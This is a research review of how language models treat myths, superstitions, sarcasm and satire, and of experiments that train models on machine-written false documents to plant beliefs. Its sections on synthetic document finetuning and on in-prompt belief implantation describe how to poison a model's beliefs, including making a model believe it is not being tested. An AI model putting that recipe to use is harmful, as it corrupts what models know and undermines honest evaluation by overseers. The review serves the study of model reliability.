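Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models to answer "True" or "False" to 50 statements and then explain. The statements came from a popular book on psychological myths and included the claims that we use only 10 percent of our brains and that handwriting reveals personality. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8 percent of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22 percent, and GPT-4o accepted 24 percent. Koopman and Zuccon compared these results with human figures of 63 and 51 percent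 from a survey of psychology students by Meinz and colleagues.

Every statement in the test counts as false, so a model that always answered "False" would get a perfect score. Koopman and Zuccon do not know why the models did better than people. They suggest that the training text may have contained more refutations than endorsements, but they could not check this because most developers do not disclose their data.

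The models generally accepted the most myths when the prompt began "I truly believe" and the fewest when it began "I'm very sceptical of". Koopman and Zuccon also searched a general collection of web passages for each myth and put the top result in the prompt. This retrieval made the models less sensitive to the opening words. With it, Llama 4 accepted none of the myths, but Gemini's acceptance rate rose from 8 to 10 percent, a difference of one myth. Koopman and Zuccon expect that passages from social media, where myths circulate, could have a different effect.

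In another experiment, they asked a language model to write a passage either explaining why the statement is a myth or arguing that it is true, and used this passage in place of the search result.

| Share of myths accepted | Asked plainly | After a passage against the myth | After a passage for the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |
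| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 0% | 65% |

Gemini and Llama 4 have indistinguishable results in the first column but very different results in the last. A plain quiz would not have shown this difference, which matters for agents because their prompts are full of retrieved pages and notes they wrote earlier. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) found that GPT-5, a newer model, also rated claims as more credible after several rounds of deceptive evidence.

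Several of the 50 myths are causal claims that an agent could act on. One is that playing classical music to infants makes them more intelligent. An agent that acted on this myth might order Mozart recordings when asked to buy things that help a baby's development. Koopman and Zuccon's results give some reason to expect that an agent would not do this, but their study did not include a shopping task.

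### Superstitions in Korean and Persian

Tests from other cultures come a little closer to showing how models act, although they measure something else. *Nunchi-Bench* (Kim and Lee, 2025) tests whether models give tactful advice to people who might go against a Korean superstition, such as the belief that eating seaweed soup on the day of an exam leads to failure. A multiple-choice quiz checks whether the model knows the belief. Then a "trap" question, which doesn't mention superstition, describes a stressed roommate who loves seaweed soup and asks whether it would be okay to make her some on exam day.

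Gemini 1.5 Pro got 30 of the 31 quiz questions right in English. On the 92 trap questions, where an answer earns two points for mentioning the right superstition and loses one for getting it wrong, it scored 22 out of a possible 184 points. When the questions identified the people involved as Korean, its score rose to 92 points. Most models correctly answered the quiz question about the Korean belief that an apple in the evening is poison, but none mentioned the belief when asked about serving apples to Korean relatives at night.

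Kim and Lee count these omissions as failures because the roommate may be upset. The models were still right about causes, since soup does not make people fail exams, and a model that recommends it is not treating the superstition as causal knowledge. This is modest evidence that a model can know a myth without the myth affecting its advice. However, a correction can also go unused. A model that knows about the apples and doesn't mention them might also know that rice doesn't dry phones and not mention that.

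*Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven small open models on Persian customs and superstitions. The models averaged 77 percent on factual questions and 55 percent on questions about situations. The factual questions also cover history and geography and are not matched to the situations, which may explain part of the gap.

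One of the situations involves folk medicine. Arman has a fever, and his mother forbids him to eat melon. The expected answer is that melon is a "cold" food that would freeze his lungs and prolong the illness, as traditional Persian medicine teaches. The prompt tells the model to respond as an Iranian insider, and the answer correctly explains the mother's reasoning. Lin and colleagues would mark the same sentence false if a model asserted it as medical fact. A high score on a test like this shows that a model is familiar with a belief, whether or not it accepts it.

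Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote two scenarios for each of 81 customs, one that respects the custom and one that violates it, so a model cannot do well by always giving the same answer. The English myth tests lack such pairs. Gemma3-12B accepted 92 percent of the proper behaviour but rejected only 31 percent of the violations. Models of this kind approved both of standing up when elders arrive and of staying seated for comfort. In one comparison, a model rejected fewer violations after further training on Persian text. Llama 3.1-8B rejected 73 percent, while a version adapted to Persian rejected 30 percent. Models can therefore lean towards yes as well as towards no, and a test made up only of myths gives inflated scores to those that lean towards no.

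### When nobody asks

If a model correctly answers that rice does not save wet phones, the correction is in its weights, and the right prompt can bring it out. Before an agent places an order, it can write the assumption behind the purchase as a question and answer it. If it does this, its quiz score is a fair guide to how often it will catch the error. A wrong quiz answer is more worrying, because the agent would probably fail its own check too.

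Without such a step, we can infer much less from the quiz score. GPT-3 answered the kilogram-of-feathers question correctly only when the prompt read like a debunking. Every question in a quiz about myths provides that kind of cue, which a request to rescue a phone lacks. Lin and colleagues warned that a good score on their benchmark does not show that a model will be equally truthful on other kinds of tasks.

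Some invented numbers show how far apart the two results can be. Suppose an agent rejects 92 percent of myths when asked, but checks its assumptions in only 10 of every 100 plans. In the other 90 it follows the popular remedy half the time. The number of plans that contain a myth is then

10 × 0.08 + 90 × 0.5 ≈ 46

If the agent never followed the popular remedy in its unchecked plans, the total would be about 1. Its quiz score would still be 92 percent, because the quiz measures only the 0.08. The other two numbers can be measured only by observing what the agent buys.

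## Tests of sarcasm, satire and joke recognition

Quizzes about misconceptions use claims that people sincerely believe, so they don't test whether a model can recognize a joke. Other tests ask a model to say whether a text is sarcastic or to explain what makes it funny. The best recent models do very well on clear examples in English, while smaller ones often take sarcasm literally. However, an agent that finds a joke while looking up how to dry a phone has to disregard it without being asked whether it is a joke. Few tests check for this, and models do worse on them.

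### Who decides what counts as sarcasm

A typical sarcasm test gives the model a short text and asks whether it is sarcastic. To grade the answers, researchers need a label for every text.

Some writers label their own sarcasm, for example by ending a forum comment with "/s". These tags are rarely wrong, since writers know what they meant. But people mostly add them when they fear that readers will miss the joke, so a researcher who counts every untagged comment as sincere will mislabel a lot of sarcasm.

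Researchers can also pay annotators to label the texts. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*, point out that people often disagree about such labels, and that "Yeah, right" can be agreement or dismissal depending on the context. The reader's background also matters. According to *Nek Minit* (2025), speakers of Indian English may not hear sarcasm in "The sun is out and I am at work yay". An annotator's label records how one reader took the text, which may differ from what the writer meant.

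The easiest way to label headlines as sarcastic or sincere is by publisher. *Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) uses a collection that counts headlines from the satirical site The Onion as sarcastic and headlines from HuffPost as sincere. A model can do well on it by learning The Onion's house style. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026) reviews earlier work in which classifiers trained to separate satire from fake news learned stylistic shortcuts instead of the content of the jokes.

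In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote posts about academic research, and Haman (2026) kept only the posts that those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 all labelled the same way. He then checked all 1,000 posts himself. The labels are clean, but the method excludes any sarcastic posts the three models labelled differently, which are probably the hardest kind.

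### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a test has 100 messages, of which 20 are sarcastic. A model flags 25 messages as sarcastic and is right about 15 of them. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are sarcastic, and recall is the share of sarcastic messages that the model flags:

precision = 15 / 25 = 0.6

recall = 15 / 20 = 0.75

F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

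F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

The model's accuracy is 85 percent because it also leaves 70 of the 80 sincere messages unflagged. A model that never flagged anything would still be 80 percent accurate, but its recall and F1 would be zero. When a test has several categories, researchers often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so that a model cannot score well by handling only the common categories.

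Majumder and Sen's results show why both measures are useful. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate headlines into the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online. On 2,344 test headlines, half of them sarcastic, Llama 3.1 had an accuracy of 49.5 percent and an F1 of 0.34. A model that always gave the same answer would get almost exactly those scores. Phi 4, the best of the four general models when given no worked examples, correctly classified 69 percent of the English headlines and 60 percent of the mixed ones. Part of this drop may come from the translations, since annotators judged 15 percent of a sample unsatisfactory. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained on headlines from the same two sites, reached 84 percent on the mixed set, though it may have learned to recognize The Onion more than sarcasm. *Nek Minit* found that models were also worse at explaining sarcasm in Australian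 and Indian English than in American English.

### Spotting sarcasm and naming its type

SarcasmBench (2024) tested only whether models could tell if a text was sarcastic. According to *RAM-SD* (2026), evaluations from this period found that large language models were the best available method but were sensitive to prompt wording and weak on cultural nuance. In one study that Song and colleagues describe, GPT-4 was roughly as good as people at judging sentiment and political stance, but not at detecting sarcasm.

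*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task. It sorts the sarcastic lines in 690 pieces of dialogue into seven types, such as deadpan (flat and emotionless), polite (insincere compliments) and brooding (frustration behind a show of politeness). A model had to label each line with one of these types or "not sarcastic". Gemini 2.5 achieved the best macro F1, 0.3664. A trained person who labelled the same lines scored 0.67 against the majority label of four other annotators.

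Naming the type of sarcasm is harder than spotting sarcasm because the types overlap and often differ only in tone of voice, which the transcript leaves out. People struggle with this too. The figures below show how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right label when prompted to reason step by step and when prompted to compare the emotion of the line with that of the situation.

| | Step-by-step prompt | Emotion prompt | Human annotator |
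|---|---|---|---|
| Not sarcastic | 91% | 66% | 95% |
| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Brooding | 6% | 9% | 39% |

With the step-by-step prompt, Claude had the highest accuracy of any model in the study, 57 percent. Its macro F1 was only 0.25 because it did well mainly on the large "not sarcastic" category.

For an agent, most of these confusions are harmless. If a user with a wet phone jokes about ordering a truckload of rice, the agent should not place the order, whether the joke is deadpan or brooding. The errors in the top row matter more, because an agent that mistakes sincerity for sarcasm would ignore real requests. With the emotion prompt, Claude made this mistake on about a third of the sincere lines. Gao and colleagues also warn that a system could carry out a sarcastic command, but they did not give the models any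 commands to carry out.

Haman's test is easier in one way, because it has a single category for sarcastic criticism. The other four are sincere criticism, sincere praise, neutral questions and descriptions of procedure. The test also includes claims about causes. One post gushes over a trial in which two minutes of mindfulness before an exam raised scores by 0.8 points out of 100. The writer is mocking the trial, but only 11 of the 59 models recognized this, and the rest labelled the post as sincere praise. An agent that made the same mistake while collecting opinions on whether mindfulness helps in exams would count the post as support.

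On average, the 59 models identified 52 percent of the sarcastic posts, compared with at least 93 percent for each of the other categories, but results varied widely between models. In a separate set of 500 sarcastic posts that an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had misclassified, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified every one, while Llama 3.2 3B identified 4 percent. Haman tested only cheap models because few researchers can afford to use the most expensive ones on large collections of text. Developers have the same reason to use a cheap model to read web pages for an agent, and their choice of model could determine whether the agent mistakes mockery for praise.

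### Explaining jokes and satirical news

A model can hardly explain a joke from surface features alone, though it can guess a yes-or-no label that way. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) asked eight models to explain 600 jokes, 150 each of four kinds: puns on a word with two meanings, puns on words that sound alike, general Reddit jokes, and topical Reddit jokes that depend on news or popular culture. One of the researchers rated all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and an explanation needed at least 4 on both to count as good.

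Puns on a word with two meanings were the easiest jokes to explain, and topical jokes were the hardest. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family, but no model could reliably explain all four kinds of joke. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length, did no better than most of the others. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

In one topical joke, the detergent brand Tide can afford a Super Bowl advertisement because of its new market in teenage snack food. The joke alludes to a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The large versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 all recognized the allusion. GPT-4o Mini identified the text as a joke but falsely explained that teenagers' messy eating had increased detergent sales.

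Newer models do much better on a similar task. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues reported a test in which models explained satirical articles from The Onion and its Australian counterpart, The Betoota Advocate. The models could search the web before identifying the real event, person or phenomenon that an article mocks and explaining how the satire works. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers from 1 to 5.

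Four small open models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 for identifying the target. About half of their answers got the lowest score, often because the model restated the article's invented people and events as fact even though it was asked to explain satire. On 100 articles from the Australian site, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 4.5 for the target and close to 5 for the explanation. The target scores are more trustworthy because three human graders agreed well about targets but poorly about explanations. The grading model also had no reference material to check claims about local events against.

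The small models' explanations improved when the prompt broke the task into steps: describe the narrator, say what the article claims on the surface, say what its author really thinks, and explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues took these steps from the literary theory of unreliable narrators, but a version without the literary terms worked about as well or better. The models' descriptions of the narrators were less convincing. For both publications, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 labeled most narrators naive, and Mistral labeled most of them mad.

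### Phare and satire recited as fact

In all these tests, the model can see from the question that the text may be a joke. The questions in *Phare*, a benchmark from the company Giskard, contain no such hint. For this benchmark, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) collected articles from The Onion and its French and Spanish counterparts, along with ironic forum posts, and had a language model turn them into questions. They then posed these to 17 models as serious questions. One asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National wins the elections. In the example of a failed answer, the model names Italy and describes a secret agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni.

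Phare does not give the models the articles, but the articles may have been in their training data, so Phare tests for jokes that a model learned in training rather than retrieved.

Three of the 17 language models under test grade each answer by majority vote. If a question assumes an invented event, such as a dog being elected US president, they are instructed to fail any answer that treats the event as real. If the question is reasonable, such as one about the second most common cause of death in the United States, they are instructed to fail only the satirical answer, in this case yoga, and to pass any other answer, even a wrong one. Human reviewers checked 99 of these verdicts and agreed with 95 percent.

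A failure on a question about an invented event is hard to interpret, because a model that was not trained on the article can also answer as if the event happened. An answer that names a different dog from the one in the article still counts as a failure. The satire score therefore combines two weaknesses, reproducing satire as fact and accepting whatever a question assumes.

The satire part has 876 test items, and about half of them tell the model to be brief. This instruction made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the satire, by up to 20 percent. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to reject a false claim. Because grading models tend to prefer longer answers, the researchers also checked 50 verdicts with the instruction and 50 without it by hand, and found three errors in each group. The effect could matter for agents that fill in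 order forms, because such a form has no field for doubts about whether the product works. An agent that reasons at length before it fills in the form may avoid the problem.

Another part of Phare tests debunking, with 580 items on alternative medicine, pseudoscience, urban legends and other false or unproven claims. The user's wording ranges from unsure ("Could it be true that...") to very confident ("I firmly believe that..."). Ten of the 17 models debunked significantly fewer claims, up to 15 percent fewer, when the user sounded confident.

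Confident users and demands for brevity did not always affect the same models. The three Claude models did significantly worse when they had to be brief, but a confident user made no significant difference to them. GPT-4o mini showed the reverse pattern. A developer who tested an agent for only one of these weaknesses could miss the other.

Phare's tool-use tests are the part of the benchmark closest to action. The model gets a request and a description of a tool, and a program checks whether it calls the tool with the right values. For example, a user wants Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, and the tool needs coordinates. One answer gave coordinates about 260 kilometres from the town. Models did worst when the request left out something the tool required, because they tended to invent the missing value instead of holding back the call. These errors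 show that a false belief can go straight into a tool call. However, the tool-use items contain no satire or myths, so although Phare separately tests whether models repeat jokes, it doesn't test whether a joke changes how they use a tool.

*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, December 2025) reports results for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models that reason before answering were better at debunking claims the user stated outright. They had no significant advantage when a question merely assumed something false, which is how Phare presents much of its satire. Tool use had hardly improved, except in Google's models. The article contradicts itself, claiming in one place that more capable models resist misinformation better and in another that there is almost no link.

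Giskard sells testing for AI systems, and Berenstein's article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration, so the company benefits when models look unreliable. Google DeepMind, whose parent company's models are among those tested, helped fund the work. Giskard has published its code and some of the test items, so others can check the first version's results.

### Recognizing a joke and leaving it out

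Labelling a text as a joke only requires a model to judge the text when asked. To keep the joke's content out of its advice on how to dry a phone, the model has to make that judgement unprompted and then let it affect what it writes. Phare tests whether models do this with jokes from their training data.

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) examined how models handle retrieved text from sources of differing reliability, citing Google's AI Overviews, which had passed on jokes as advice. When asked, all the models tested could correctly say which kinds of source were more reliable. They then answered questions about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so they could find the answers only in the documents in the prompt. Some of these documents imitated an encyclopedia or a newspaper, and others imitated fan fiction, the anonymous forum 4chan or unsigned conspiracy theories.

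In one task, the only relevant document was unreliable. The models had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say so if they did not know the answer. Every model failed more than 35 percent of the time, and most repeated the unreliable information almost every time. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, for example when an encyclopedia entry gave an agency's budget as $11 billion and a character in a story recalled $9.5 billion. The models could evidently tell the sources apart when they had both.

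Models that reason before answering did better, apparently because they first wrote down a judgement of each source. Some still copied a bad figure from their own notes right after warning against it. The test prompts explicitly told the models to weigh their sources, which a user asking how to save a phone would not do. An agent may therefore do worse than these models, although its search might also find a reliable page that contradicts the joke.

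Recognizing a joke may also not be enough, because a joke can rest on a claim that people believe. Reddy, Biradar and Saumya (2025), in *Deceptive Humor*, had GPT-4o write 9,000 jokes based on claims that fact-checking sites had rejected, in English and four Indian languages. One joke about shoddy Chinese products makes an exception for COVID, relying on the claim that China manufactured the virus. Models must rate how satirical each joke is on a three-level scale and identify its type of humour. On the English jokes, the model with the best overall results got the level right 44 percent of the time. But even a perfect score would not show whether a model had rejected the claim about the virus.

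Someone could make the same kind of joke about the rice trick, for example by writing that their phone has spent so long in rice that it has applied for a job at a sushi bar. A model that labels this as a joke has recognized that the job application isn't real, but it may still treat rice as a fix for wet phones.

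## Experiments that train models on false documents

Outsiders rarely know which tips, jokes and debunkings a model trained on, so tests of a finished model cannot show how the rice trick got into its answers. Some researchers therefore write false documents themselves, train a model on them and compare its behaviour before and after. They have found that a false claim can spread from the documents into the plans and code the model writes, as long as the documents repeat the claim consistently and it isn't absurd. Warnings on the documents do surprisingly little to prevent this. But nearly all the documents are sincere in tone, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about jokes and folklore.

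### Sources with a track record

In an early experiment, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model comes to rely more on sources that have been right before. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, first posted in 2023, they gave Pythia, a small language model, two further stages of training.

The first stage contains definitions such as:

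qwerty xyz Cleopatra

Here "xyz" is a made-up alias for Cleopatra, and "qwerty" is a random string, or tag, that stands for the source of the definition. Elsewhere, the training text includes questions and answers about xyz, for example that xyz was a queen. Definitions tagged "qwerty" always agree with these answers. Another tag, say "mnbvcx", marks definitions that are always wrong. One of them might say that abc is Socrates, while the answers about abc fit somebody else. The model can predict the answers better if it uses the definitions tagged "qwerty" and ignores those tagged "mnbvcx".

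The second stage contains only new definitions, with no questions. Suppose one, tagged "qwerty", defines qwe as Marie Curie, and another, tagged "mnbvcx", defines rty as Isaac Newton. The researchers then ask what qwe and rty did for a living. The model answered such questions better for aliases with the reliable tag, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag in the second.

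The difference was small but statistically significant. It grew when the tags indicated accuracy more reliably, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and they could not explain why.

In the first stage, the model also learned some of the wrong definitions, even though ignoring them would have improved its predictions. The researchers think this happened simply because the alias and the name appeared next to each other.

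Krasheninnikov and colleagues explain what it means for a model to take in a statement with the example of a model that has read that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and sends a tourist there. In their own tests, they only asked models for short facts about famous people.

### Forty thousand documents about cake

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to testing action. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. One of their claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The method has four steps:

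1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, come up with ideas for each kind, write the documents and then revise them. Slocum and colleagues made 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for roughly $80.
3. Put a short marker at the top of each document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without this step, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
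4. Train an existing assistant on the mixture. In most of the experiments this was Llama 3.3 70B, a model released by Meta.

The researchers did this separately for 24 false claims, which they sorted into four grades of plausibility. The table's last column gives their description of how often the trained models relied on the claim in agent tasks.

| Grade | Claims | Example | Use in agent tasks |
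|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days | High, though the untrained model also often favoured the false version |
| Events before the data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | High |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | High |
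| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Bakers bake cakes at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law | Lower |

Slocum and colleagues studied belief depth, their term for how much an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps the claim when challenged, and whether it represents the claim internally the way it represents true statements. They compared synthetic document finetuning with a persuasive instruction in the prompt and with a direct edit to the weights that store a fact.

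### Smart ovens and trading desks

In the agent tasks, the claim mattered only indirectly. A model trained on the cake documents might have to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a recipe. The task came with tools and realistic requirements but included no question about baking temperature. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then judged whether the response fitted the false claim or the true one.

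Models trained on false documents regularly built the false claims into software they were asked to write, except when the claims were egregious. The oven task falls in the grade with the weakest effect, because the researchers class the cake claim as egregious. The result for the other three grades is still notable, because what the models learned by predicting documents carried over to software requests, which look nothing like textbooks or news articles.

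The rates leave out responses that the judge found ambiguous. For example, a program that lets the user set the oven temperature might be excluded. If 45 out of 100 responses clearly use the false claim, 15 clearly use the true one, and 40 are ambiguous, the rate is 45 / 60 = 75 percent, even though fewer than half of all the responses clearly use the false claim.

One of the subtle claims resembles real folklore. Many traders watch for price changes at percentages derived from the Fibonacci sequence, and sceptics dismiss this as superstition. The false documents explained the practice with an invented finding that human brains are naturally drawn to these percentages. When Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to improve a failing trading program, it cited the invented research and wrote code to train a forecasting model on the supposed effect.

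A model whose weights the researchers had edited directly did not mention the invented discovery, so they give its response as an example of not using the implanted claim. But its plan still calculated the Fibonacci levels and alerted traders when prices came near them. This isn't proof that the model trusted the folklore, because the task description had mentioned that traders cluster around "percentage-based retracement levels", and the edit itself may have had some effect. But it does show that a judge looking for the implanted story can miss a plan that relies on a popular belief without repeating any story about it.

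The trading task also covers only part of what an agent does. The prompt lists five tools, including one for testing a strategy against past prices, but the model replies with one long plan and some code. It never runs the test, so it never sees a result that might make it drop the idea.

Other tasks tested less direct consequences of the false claims. In their summary of the work, Slocum and colleagues describe asking the model trained on the cake claim to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that has absorbed the claim should give a higher estimate. The false claims influenced such estimates in both the trained models and the models given a persuasive prompt, while direct edits mostly failed to have this effect.

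### Claims under challenge

The persuasive prompt did about as well as training in these tasks, but its effect was less durable when the researchers challenged the claim. They told models that their recent training had included something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models that had the claim only from the prompt often gave it up, whereas models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes defended it with details from the invented world. So even when both write the same plan, the prompted model is more likely to correct it when someone objects.

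Asking for more reasoning made almost no difference either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. In one case the model noted that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still chose the implanted 450°F. It switched between the false claim and the true one in at most a tenth of its reasoning texts.

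Beliefs in egregiously false claims were more brittle. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to find the error in a text. A quiz that asked for the error would therefore have missed the model's use of the false law. This mismatch is a version of the problem that the belief–action gap is meant to measure, and training alone produced it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* cautions that beliefs implanted this way may also be role-play or depend on context, and that checking them is no easier than checking the beliefs a model already had.

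For the third measure, the researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, again except for the egregious claims. A stricter probe, trained on examples of other implanted claims, identified most of the false ones, but it missed all of the claims about recent events and three of the five about earlier events. The stricter probe may have detected something other than disbelief, such as the synthetic documents' unusually frequent use of words for surprise. One of the features it relied on responds to conspiracy theories and other well-known but unsupported ideas. This hints that models have some internal marker for claims that are popular and untrue, which ideally would also respond to the rice trick.

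Contrary evidence from the web reduced adherence to the implanted claim more than argument did. Adherence fell substantially when a simulated agent's search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a model that had not been trained on the false claim was swayed about as much by a search result supporting it, despite having correct prior knowledge. The models followed the search result in both cases. If an agent looks up wet phones before buying anything, whether it acts on a myth from training may therefore depend on which page it finds.

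### Repetition against reputation

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to see what made the training work. The models absorbed the false claims equally well whether the documents attributed them to well-known people and institutions, used invented names, or gave no affiliations. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened some of the results, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause isn't clear.

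Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim directly mattered much more than whether they were realistic. Variety also mattered. When all 40,000 documents were paraphrases of one text, the model could still repeat the claim when asked, but was much less likely to use it in other tasks. When the documents were of many different kinds, the model did both. This is a problem for anyone who relies on quizzes, because two collections of text can produce the same quiz score but different plans.

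For most claims, the effect appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and for the egregious ones it kept growing beyond that. Repeating a small set of documents instead of writing new ones also weakened the effect for egregious claims. Acceptance of one such claim, about a supposedly common programming practice, fell from 80 to 50 percent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones. The probability that the untrained model already gave to the false answer predicted success best, better than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility.

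The source did matter in the experiment with tags, but those tags were unusually reliable. A definition tagged "qwerty" was always right, and using it helped the model predict thousands of answers. The name of a famous university is a much weaker sign of accuracy, because anyone can put it in a document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the effect of their tags shrank as the tags became less reliable, so a weak effect from famous names is roughly what we would expect.

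Training on many documents may also hide a small preference for trusted sources. Suppose that a document from a trusted source counts for 20 percent more than one from an unknown source, and that a model adopts a claim after 6,000 documents from unknown sources. Then 5,000 documents from trusted sources would have the same effect. After 40,000 documents of either kind, the results would look much the same. Reputation could therefore matter for a claim that appears on a few pages but hardly matter for a widespread one. This can't be the whole explanation, because famous names also didn't help on a harder test, in which the model compared full accounts of the true and false versions.

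Something similar happens with text in prompts. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from social media until the less credible information was repeated.

The rice trick has most of the properties that led models to adopt false claims. It sounds plausible, always takes the same form, and turns up in household columns, forum posts and conversations about ruined holidays. On this evidence, the number of other people who repeat it probably matters more than the good reputation of the accountants' columnist.

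### Documents that admit to being false

The experiments closest to jokes and satire use false documents that are labeled as false. Slocum and colleagues labeled each document, in a sentence at the top, as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a second version they called it a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and in a third they listed its false parts one by one. When asked, the models easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy. Training on them still implanted the claims about as well as training on documents without the labels, except for egregiously false claims.

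*Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) reports a starker result with Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Strongly worded notices before and after each document said that none of it had happened. The trained model identified the claim as fictional in 22 percent of its answers, the same rate as a model trained on the documents without the notices. Across four sets of documents, models trained with the notices identified the claims as fictional only about 9 percent of the time. Penman calls this effect negation neglect, a term from earlier work by Mayne and colleagues.

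The same models have no trouble with such notices when the document is in the prompt. Penman suggests that a notice may be too short to have much influence in training, where the model learns to predict every token of a long document and only a few of those tokens belong to the notice. The loss function gives some support to this idea, since learning to predict "Sheeran won the gold medal" lowers the loss on that sentence whether or not a notice precedes it.

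However, a model can learn false claims without repeating them in its ordinary answers. In one variation of their experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that certain false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suspect that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. This fits Andreas's view that a model learns what different writers would say. But the method worked completely only with conversations. Adding the instruction to ordinary documents gave weaker protection, and real satire appears in a model's training data as documents.

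Penman's own remedy changes the training instead of the text. He trained an additional network to alter the gradients, the proposed adjustments to the model's weights that each document produces. He adjusted this network until training on the documents alone made the model answer as it did when its prompt said that the content was fictional. The network also worked on documents it had never processed. With it, models described the false content as fictional about 91 percent of the time, without any notices in the text, and scored as well as before on TruthfulQA. The tests only cover answers to questions. To use the network against satire, a developer would first have to identify which documents are satirical.

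### Web addresses as labels

A simpler idea is to tell the model where each text comes from. Three studies from 2025 did this in pretraining by putting a label before each document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) used web addresses as labels and found that the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, was specific enough, but an ending such as ".org" was not. The paper suggests that the labels let a model give more weight to useful sources. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens did as well on standard tests as one trained without them on 100 billion.

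The studies' results differ for other labels. Topic labels helped in the first study, but neither topic nor quality labels helped in the second. The difference is probably due to how fine the categories were. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that topic and quality information both help when the categories are fine enough, but make no noticeable difference when they are coarse.

A site's address would distinguish The Onion from a repair guide, so such labels could help a model keep satire apart from advice. But these studies measured how fast models learn and how well they perform in general, not which false claims they pick up. Models that learn faster might also learn a site's errors faster. The labels would have to work better than Penman's notices, which explicitly labeled the text as untrue. They might, because web addresses appear before millions of documents, giving the model far more chances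 to learn what they indicate about reliability, as it did with the tags in the 2023 experiment.

### A prompt that works like training

Synthetic document finetuning requires new training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that treats any statement in a special part of its prompt as something it already knows. They wanted to use it in safety tests, where a model may have to believe that it is not being tested.

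In one experiment, researchers had a language model write documents about each of thousands of false facts. During training, each fact appeared in a special part of the prompt, followed by a document about it. The researchers included some true facts so that the model would not learn to treat that part of the prompt as a sign of falsehood. After training, they put new false facts there and asked the model questions about them.

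A response counted as belief only if it followed the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions, responses met this standard 9 percent of the time before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. Each tenfold increase in facts added about ten percentage points. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped, and the effect was weaker on false facts from public datasets.

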